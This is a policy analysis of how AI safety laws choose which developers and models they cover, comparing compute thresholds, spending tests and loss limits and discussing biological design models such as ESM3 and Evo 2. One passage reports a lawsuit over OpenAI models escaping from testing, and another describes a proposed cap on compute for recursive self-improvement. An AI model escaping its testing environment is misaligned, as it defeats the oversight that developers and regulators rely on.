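
Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some dangers have little to do with the properties of a model. For example, a developer can guard its weights well and still let a foreign government steal its training method. It can also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to catch saboteurs. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by requiring a large developer's framework to cover internal governance and the security of unreleased weights, but it doesn't mention the security of training methods.

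Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of the paper's examples, a company has a powerful model that can carry out long tasks by itself but lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has this information. Someone who connected the two could do things that neither model could do alone. If the weaker model fell below SB 53's compute threshold, the company would have to assess only the powerful one.

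A model-based law also has to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and add tools to them, so a broad definition would require a report for every minor change, while a narrow one would miss important changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they have found in any of their models, released or not, and report major decisions in between. The law would then not need to define a new model.

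Supporters of regulating the company compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a company can't usually make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. They supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. A 2026 proposal in Lawfare also borrows from finance. It would require all frontier developers to follow the rules of a self-regulatory body, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts.

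A law can regulate companies without a spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which company-wide duties apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, which they call a sensible intermediate step. The hybrid would cover the cases of the stolen training method, the saboteur and the pair of models. Anyone who proposes choosing companies by what they spend has to show that spending is easier to measure than compute or a better guide to danger.

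### Counting dollars instead of operations

Training compute has become hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. They also ask what happens if a covered model discovers a more efficient design that the developer then uses to train a powerful new model below the threshold. Lawmakers could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to look for answers that exempted them.

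Using a company's total yearly spending avoids some of this difficulty, because the total includes failed runs without anyone having to decide which model they belonged to.

However, spending can be easy to split. A laboratory that spends $1.2 billion a year could split into three companies spending $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few well-known firms. Their reply is convincing if the statute combines the spending of affiliates, as SB 53 does with revenue.

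A spending test must also define which costs count as AI costs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work if the rules counted only the final training run and ignored repeated computations and abandoned attempts. A test meant to cover the whole company has to count those too.

The leading companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update a company-based test less often and could follow the changes without much technical knowledge. A high spending threshold also exempts small firms directly, whereas a compute threshold exempts them only while computing is expensive.

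### From revenue to spending

SB 53 is already partly a company-based law, because its heavier duties depend on group revenue. But a laboratory can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before it has any revenue, a gap that two later bills address by counting spending.

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), which Representative Lightner introduced in June 2025, measures compute in dollars instead of operations, and across the whole company. It defines a large developer as one that has developed a general model with at least $5 million of computing power and has also developed models with at least $100 million of computing power in total over the previous 12 months. An early version of New York's bill used the same two figures. The Michigan bill values computing at market rates for cloud services, so a developer can't get below the thresholds through a discount from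 a chip supplier.

The two tests together can cover a company that has no very large model. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost $7 million, so $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24. A company that trained 20 models of that size in a year would meet both tests, although each model would have used only about 7% of SB 53's compute threshold.

Michigan's duties also extend to a company's smaller models. The developer's safety protocol may leave out general models that pose little critical risk, but it must describe how the developer identifies them. The developer must also publish a report every 90 days. For each listed type of risk, the report must assess whichever of the developer's general models, released or not, would be the most dangerous without safeguards, unless that assessment is unchanged since the last report. If a company's small chatbot would be more useful for making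 viruses than its largest model, the company would have to report on the small one.

House Bill 4668 still defines its hazard as catastrophic harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model only assists, so it could cover the gang that attacks a power grid with a chatbot's instructions. The bill would require yearly outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A committee approved it in September 2025, and it was referred again a week later. LegiPlex's *House Bill 4668* (2025) showed no progress after that.

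Congress has a bill that uses operations, revenue and spending together. In July 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of their discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), any developer of a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish basic reports and notify the government of incidents. The higher tiers depend on what the developer and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months:

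| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that tying the bill's coverage to research spending would spare start-ups (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

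*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the Canary Institute's blog, praises the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) for closing what it calls the "Ilya loophole", named after Ilya Sutskever. Investors valued his company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion while it had almost nothing on its website. The discussion draft applied a revenue test alone, so a rich laboratory with no sales could have trained frontier models without any duties under the bill. The new bill closes only half of the loophole, because a developer counts as large only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test. A laboratory that spends $5 billion and earns nothing therefore stays in the lowest tier, where it must report incidents but needs no safety framework.

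The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If smaller developers became dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to them. In its post, the Canary Institute recommends reversing this rule for the compute threshold. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

### The five fastest-moving laboratories

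California may go further towards regulating companies. In early December 2026, Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta proposed the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Becker's official page, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, confirms the bill but gives only its general aims. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them.

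These companies would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how much computing power they use for safety and how much for new capabilities. Independent evaluators would check the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power a company may use for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

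Some rules have to apply to companies, and a cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement is one example. No test of a single model could measure how a company divides its computing power between projects. But a cap on a share doesn't limit the total. If the cap were 20%, a company with 500,000 chips could use 100,000 of them for self-improvement, and 200,000 after doubling its stock.

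If a law covers the five fastest laboratories, the list can change without an amendment. But the sixth-fastest laboratory may be just as dangerous as the fifth. The statute would also need to define speed, because spending, growth in computing power and improvement on tests could each produce a different five.

Focal News reports that Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November over the escape of its models from testing. The escape supports the argument for duties that cover a company's internal work. It does little to help decide whether spending or compute should determine which companies a law covers, because either test would have covered OpenAI.

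The bill has a reasonable chance of a hearing because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

### How closely spending follows danger

Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds to tests of company size. They would judge a threshold by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how easily developers can tell whether it applies to them, and how well it adapts to change. On risk, they acknowledge that a model gives better answers when it has more computing power to reason with, but they argue that when two models have the same amount of that power, the one trained with more compute tends to do better.

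A company's budget is a less direct guide to what its models can do. One company might spend $1.2 billion a year on dozens of mediocre chatbots, while another spends $600 million on a single outstanding model. A $1 billion spending threshold would cover only the first. The threshold also doesn't show when a given budget becomes enough to build something dangerous.

The California report's caution about company-level tests concerned measures such as the number of employees, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Spending on AI is a better measure, especially if the law counts only spending on compute, an option Ball and Ramakrishnan allow. A test of compute spending would be fairly close to a company-wide compute threshold.

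For the largest developers, it may matter little whether the law regulates the company or the model. A joint essay by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as one way to avoid arguments about what counts as compute. It also predicts that the most advanced abilities will keep appearing where developers use the most compute. If so, both approaches will cover roughly the same few large companies and differ mainly over small, new or unusual developers.

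### An institute and two new entrants

Three hypothetical developers show where the tests differ. A non-profit biology institute spends $60 million a year and releases a protein-design model that can design new toxins. A well-funded start-up with $10 million in revenue spends $1.5 billion in a year and releases an open-weight chatbot trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A lean start-up, also with $10 million in revenue, spends $80 million and releases an open-weight chatbot trained with 3 × 10^25 operations that performs almost as well as the first start-up's.

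| Rule | Biology institute | Well-funded start-up | Lean start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No duties | Lighter duties | No duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Michigan HB 4668 | No duties | Full duties | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | No duties | Lighter duties | No duties |
| EU AI Act | No safety duties | Safety duties | Safety duties |

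The spending tests work best in the case of the well-funded start-up. SB 53 gives it only the lighter duties because it has hardly any revenue. The sample test would cover it as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in the current year. Michigan's bill would also cover it, since the start-up's computing would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's rate.

None of the American rules in the table covers the lean start-up, and lowering the $1 billion figure enough to include it would also bring in many of the small firms that the test is meant to exempt. Only the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covers it, provided it offers its model in Europe. Anyone can download the start-up's chatbot, so the danger from misuse depends on what the chatbot can do and hardly at all on the start-up's budget.

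Ball and Ramakrishnan's test is even further from covering the biology institute. It counts only spending on broadly capable models, so it would exclude the institute even at $2 billion a year. Without that condition, the test would cover a drug company that spent over $1 billion on AI but would still miss an institute that spent $60 million. To include the institute, a spending test would have to drop the condition and set a very low threshold, and it would then cover a great many harmless laboratories. If a leading AI company had made the same protein-design model, company-wide duties could apply to it, although the model would be equally dangerous in either case.

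Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of this. They expect that dangerous abilities might one day spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating those. A separate company-based scheme might work while only a manageable number of firms had such models. Strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are most confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence. That protection wouldn't require identifying dangerous developers in advance.

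## Does training compute still identify the most dangerous models?

The arguments for compute thresholds, capability tests and spending tests depend partly on whether the models that take the most computing to train still have the most dangerous abilities. Most of the evidence comes from tests of science, mathematics and programming, which have enough public results to compare. These tests are only indirect evidence of danger. A model that gets better at graduate chemistry is probably also better at helping someone make a nerve agent, but the two abilities may not improve at the same rate.

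### Why equal compute no longer means equal ability

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to the joint essay by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. Counting operations therefore mostly measured pre-training, and more pre-training reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now combine several training activities, and an operation improves a model's abilities far more in some than in others.

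The essay's main example is *reasoning training*, which uses reinforcement learning and other late-stage training to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% and its o1, on the high setting, scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. The essay's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. OpenAI has not published the figures. Some of the gain came from inference compute, because o1 spends longer on each answer.

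Both models date from 2024 and newer ones have long overtaken them, but they show how poorly a compute threshold captures such a jump. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Adding 10% for the second model gives about 4.2 × 10^25. Both are above the EU's threshold and below SB 53's, so neither law would distinguish between them.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's data show little difference in pre-training quality between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from reasoning and training done after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later o3 had roughly the same prediction error after pre-training,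 but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Some rules also leave out part of the compute used to develop a model. Developers increasingly train models on *synthetic data*, meaning text written by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU's rules count this compute, while Biden's executive order did not. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and another 3 × 10^25 to generate the data. The model passes a threshold of 10^26 if the rule counts both, but falls a fifth short if it counts only training.

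*Reward models* raise the same problem. These separate models score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and the quality of the scores largely determines what that other model learns. A developer may generate millions of answers to train one reward model. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but according to the essay, the existing rules leave out the compute used to create reward models.

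Tools add to a model's abilities after training has ended. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model a much better programmer by connecting it to programming tools and databases. A company can improve the tools every month while the model's training compute stays the same.

Legislators could account for more efficient pre-training by lowering the threshold from time to time. Accounting for developers' shift toward using compute for reasoning training is harder, because legislators would need to know how many operations of pre-training improve a model as much as one operation of reasoning training. Researchers don't have a reliable answer, and it probably depends on how good the model was before reasoning training.

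*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that large pre-training runs suited regulators because they need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, and because their results are fairly predictable. If companies found other ways to build frontier models, more of them could do so, and officials could no longer simply watch a few well-known companies. The EU's act refers to the "cumulative compute" used for training, and Caputo thinks lawyers would have to stretch that phrase quite far to cover the new methods.

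Caputo also cited growing evidence that pre-training was running out of good text and that its gains might be stalling. That worry looks much weaker now. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pre-training began improving again with GPT-5.3 and that the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is very large.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

If a model below the threshold can match a larger one by using more compute to answer, the threshold protects against much less than it seems to. Ruiloba Portilla tested whether this happens in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute has an interest in the answer because it has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations.

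The analysis matches public test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, with Epoch's estimates of training compute. It covers four benchmarks: a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (a broad set of very hard questions), and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into bands by training compute and by the number of tokens the model wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. The comparison shows how many more tokens models trained with less compute need to reach the same score.

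In every period Ruiloba Portilla looked at, extra tokens raised scores up to a point, after which scores levelled off or fell. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens, so the best results needed both more training compute and extra tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as many tokens, to perform equally well. The analysis's own figures give a lower ratio. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300, a difference of 14 times, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both results fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude, but using 1.4 instead of 1.2 overstates the number of tokens needed by about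 three-quarters.

Counting tokens probably overstates the increase in compute further, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the smaller model has a third as many parameters, its 14-fold increase in tokens requires less than five times as much compute.

A 14-fold increase in tokens may not matter to someone planning an attack. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the larger model's 111,300 tokens cost about $1.10 and the smaller model's 1.6 million cost $16. A company that answers a billion questions a day would notice the difference, but a person who wants one set of instructions would hardly care. The limit on what the smaller model can do, however long it runs, is therefore much better protection against an attack than the cost of running it for longer.

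That ceiling varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of using tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks. If designing a weapon resembles the harder tasks, a training-compute threshold remains more useful, though none of these benchmarks tests weapon design.

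The evidence is also thin. For most closed models, the training compute figure is an outsider's estimate, and the best results in two bands may come from models of different ages and different companies. The analysis covers only one attempt at each test, so it leaves out trying many times and keeping the best result. That method suits hacking particularly well, because an attacker can often check automatically whether malicious code works.

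Toby Ord, whose argument Ruiloba Portilla was testing, also suggested that a developer could let a model think at great length, train a new model of similar size on its best answers, and repeat the process. The data cannot show whether companies do this, but the long thinking it requires is getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' general index fell about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold if one outlying group is excluded. A rule that counted only the final training run would miss most of the compute used in this process.

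### How quickly 10^26 goes out of date

Suppose that a model trained with 10^26 operations is the first that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer can reach it with 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The requirement drops to 10^25 after about 2.1 years:

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1

From then on, a company could train a model with this ability using a tenth of the compute at which SB 53 begins to apply.

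The threefold rate is only an assumption. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much the required compute fell between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

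| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation (halves every 16 months) | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years |
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| *The Role of Compute Thresholds* (halves every nine months) | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Assumed rate | Threefold | 2.1 years |

The differences between these rates matter for the argument that legislators can deal with smaller models later. If the dangerous ability had appeared on the day Newsom signed SB 53, a California law passed in 2027 would take effect about two months after the training compute needed for that ability fell to 10^25 operations at the assumed rate. At Patel and Han's rate, the law would take effect well over a year before the compute fell that far.

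Patel and Han's rate is probably too low for the largest models. Their biggest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of SB 53's threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, a new design saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Small experiments would show little of that gain.

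Their figure also covers only pre-training. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that reasoning models gained as much on certain benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. By that estimate, a single innovation cut the training compute needed for those tasks from 10^26 to 10^25. Two to three and a half years therefore seems a fair range for ordinary progress, though the requirement could also drop suddenly.

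### Whether the pace is rising

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the *pre-training loss* of the company's models, which is their average error in predicting text they have not seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

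This doesn't mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast, because the chart plots loss against release date, and loss falls both when developers use compute more efficiently and when they use more of it. If larger training runs explain the change, the new models are further above the threshold, and compute is still a good way to identify them. If efficiency explains it, smaller developers may soon build equally capable models with far less compute, and a fixed threshold will go out of date sooner.

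One fairly mundane explanation for the jump combines research gains with more computing power. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. If so, much of the jump is catching up, and progress should slow again. However, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

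The measurement has problems too. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the scores. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

The timing looks different when measured by what finished models can do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Both changes could reflect the arrival of large-scale reasoning training.

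Models are improving faster than they did in 2023, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether the compute needed for a fixed ability is also falling faster. If that compute fell fourfold a year instead of 1.9-fold, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in 1.7 years instead of 3.6.

### How many models pass the thresholds

Epoch's public estimates contained three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026, according to CSIS: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26.

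The true numbers are almost certainly higher, because many developers don't disclose their training compute and the list includes only models whose compute outsiders can reasonably estimate. The newest of the three, Grok 4, came out in July 2025, and the list omits Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed the US government a month before the count.

These tallies are unreliable. Kumar and Manning cite an April 2025 count by Epoch of about 30 models above 10^25, but the CSIS figures from a year later add up to only about 18. The total number of models released cannot fall, so the two counts must use different criteria or estimates.

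Kumar and Manning forecast the numbers to 2028. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30–40% of it would go into training models for release. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the ranges that contained 90% of the results.

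| By the end of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32–64 | 3–11 |
| 2026 | 51–119 | 12–38 |
| 2027 | 76–201 | 27–81 |
| 2028 | 103–306 | 45–148 |

The public count of three in May 2026 matches the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025. Secrecy could explain the low figure, and so could really slower growth in the size of training runs, if companies have moved compute from training to research experiments and to serving customers. The forecast also relies on only seven years of history and on a database of notable models, which leaves out many lesser ones. It may be too high for the EU, because some of the models will never go on sale there.

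Developers have a commercial reason to keep these figures secret. OpenAI released its loss data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which acknowledges that publication gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Anthropic published its own curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which notes that laboratories rarely share such data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, a month earlier, Anthropic had let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

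A compute threshold is harder to check when developers keep their training compute secret. EU rules require a provider to notify the Commission when its model passes 10^25 operations. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish basic facts about them, but not the operation count. A developer that publishes nothing may have stayed below the 10^26 threshold or ignored the law, and the public usually can't tell which.

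### Thresholds tied to the largest run

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, which could overwhelm the officials who supervise them. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one that covers any model trained over the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest existing model. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

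A steady workload is attractive, but the rule matches the danger less well each year. Suppose the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold is a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26. A model trained with 10^26 operations would then be exempt, though the same amount of compute would have brought it under the law a year earlier. The later model will probably be more capable, since at Patel and Han's rate its developer gets 1.9 times as much out of each operation as a developer did the year before.

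The compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls 1.9-fold a year, while the threshold rises fourfold. A year after an ability is first seen in a model at the threshold, a model can therefore have it with about an eighth of the compute set by the new threshold. If the threshold were fixed, the model would need about half the threshold's compute.

A relative threshold suits a law that aims to study whatever is newest, because unfamiliar abilities are most likely to appear in the largest models, but it is a poor fit for a law about nerve agents. It also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, one of the figures developers most want to protect. Unless a regulator learned that figure and published a threshold, a smaller company could not tell before training whether the law would cover its model.

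### Prediction error as a replacement

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss, and promise not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A law could also use loss to decide which models it covers. Unlike a count of training operations, loss reflects better data and algorithms, so a model that reached the threshold loss with a third of the compute would still be covered.

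A limit on loss would also miss the effects of later training, because loss measures only pre-training. GPT-4o and o3 would look alike, while total training compute includes at least some of the difference between them. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's reply, adds that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more from reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

Companies could also manipulate a model's measured loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the text that actually comes next. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. If a very capable model always assigned the letter Z a probability of zero, its loss would become infinite, the worst possible score, the first time a Z appeared in the test text. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler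 ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training. Larsen and colleagues still support limits on loss as one part of a slowdown, but compute is easier to check when deciding which models a law covers.

### What compute can still sort

The best evidence for using compute as a measure concerns companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up by being more efficient. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Smaller companies can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the output of their models. But the leaders can invent and copy methods too, and they have more compute for the experiments that new methods require. The essay concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can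 compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap.

That finding is about a company's whole computing budget, most of which goes into experiments instead of final training runs, so it gives weaker support to a test applied to individual models. Epoch notes that the best American and Chinese models are not always those trained with the most compute, and that Grok 3 and Grok 4, two of the three models known to exceed 10^26, were probably inefficient for their size.

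SB 53's threshold does worse with the early reasoning models. Epoch's speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25 operations, and its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which came close to o1 on some benchmarks, is 4 × 10^24. By these estimates, neither would have counted as a frontier model if SB 53 had been in force, although o1 introduced a new kind of ability. The EU's threshold would have covered o1 but not R1. Defenders of the filter expect the largest models to give early warning of what smaller ones will do, but here the early warning would have come from o1, which SB 53 would have excluded.

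Training compute is therefore only a rough guide to capability. A hundredfold difference between two general models from the same year is strong evidence of which is more capable. A tenfold difference is usually informative, but a twofold or threefold difference is weak evidence, because reasoning training, good tools or better data can outweigh it. These comparisons don't help with specialised biological models, whose totals aren't comparable with a chatbot's, or with distilled models, whose totals leave out the compute used to train the larger model they learned from.

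A measure this coarse works better with a low threshold, because the models near the line then matter less. Lowering the American threshold to the EU's 10^25 would raise the number of models covered by the end of 2028 from 81 to 165, in Kumar and Manning's median forecast. If testing a model costs $1 million, as in the earlier invented example, testing the extra 84 would cost $84 million, slightly more than Heim and Koessler's estimate of the computing cost of a single training run at 10^26.

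## Does biological danger lie in large general models or small specialised ones?

Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 operations would still leave out models that work only with biological data. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Training compute is known for only a few of them, and for the specialised ones it ranges from about 10^17 to 10^24 operations. The three state laws and the EU's code all list biological weapons among their harms, but if the danger comes from small specialised models, they don't cover the models responsible. This gap matters much less if the danger comes mainly from large chatbots.

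### What ESM3 and Evo 2 do

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. The AI model ESM3 works with the chain, the shape and the function together. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that now belongs to the research organisation Biohub, trained it to fill in hidden parts of known proteins. A user can supply a fragment of a chain, part of a shape or a keyword for a function, and the model proposes the rest.

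Biohub's *ESM3* describes using the model to design a fluorescent protein. One of the first 96 candidates glowed about 50 times more dimly than natural fluorescent proteins. The developers gave that design back to the model, tested 96 more candidates and found one about as bright as the natural proteins, though only 58% of its sequence matched its closest known relative. The model narrowed an enormous search, but people still had to make and test the candidates.

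Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, does similar work with DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, and can generate sequences about a million letters long. It has 40 billion parameters. If each base pair counts as a token, its training compute was about 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula.

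ESM3 comes in three sizes. Biohub says the largest, with 98 billion parameters, took just over 10^24 operations to train. Only the smallest, with 1.4 billion, is available for anyone to download. Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* lists 771 billion tokens of training data for it, which by the same formula comes to about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for a single pass. Scaling down from the largest version gives about 1.5 × 10^22. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) apply the 10^24 figure to the smallest version, for which it is probably about a hundred times too high. This error affects their legal argument because it puts the downloadable model above the EU's 10^23 threshold instead of below it.

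### Where ESM3 drops out of the rules

SB 53's compute threshold is nearly 100 times the compute used to train the largest ESM3 model. A version trained with a hundred times as much compute would also have to count as a general model to be covered. Biohub trained ESM3 on proteins from across the natural world, and it performs many protein tasks, but all its output describes proteins, so a court would probably not find it "designed for generality of output". Even if ESM3 counted as a general model, Biohub would need a safety framework only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue. The hazard definition is the requirement ESM3 could most plausibly meet, since a model that designed a working toxin would arguably be providing expert-level assistance with a weapon.

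The largest ESM3 model exceeds the 10^23 training compute threshold in the European Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models, but it may not meet the language requirement. Even if it counts as general-purpose, the EU's safety duties would apply only if it had been trained with ten times more compute than it was, or if the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk.

| Test | Largest ESM3 | Evo 2 | Downloadable ESM3 |
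|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate training compute | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 10^22 |
| SB 53: above 10^26 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| SB 53: general model | Probably fail | Probably fail | Probably fail |
| EU: above 10^23 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| EU: generates language | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| EU: above 10^25 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, and also consider whether it should. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They base these judgements on the model's documentation and ran no experiments, so the paper is more persuasive about the law than about the danger.

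### Whether protein sequences count as language

The guidelines refer to models that "generate language" without specifying human language. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that ESM3 already qualifies because it processes and generates amino acid sequences, whose combinations carry meaning much as words do. On this reading, the Commission could bring the larger biological models under the Act just by publishing a clarification.

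The guidelines make Hopkins's reading hard to accept. In them, the Commission explains that it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it mentions speech. Qureshi and colleagues infer that the Commission meant human language. Hopkins's reading would also cover too much. It would count a chess program that writes its moves in standard notation as generating language, yet the Commission gives chess models as an example of what the guidelines exclude.

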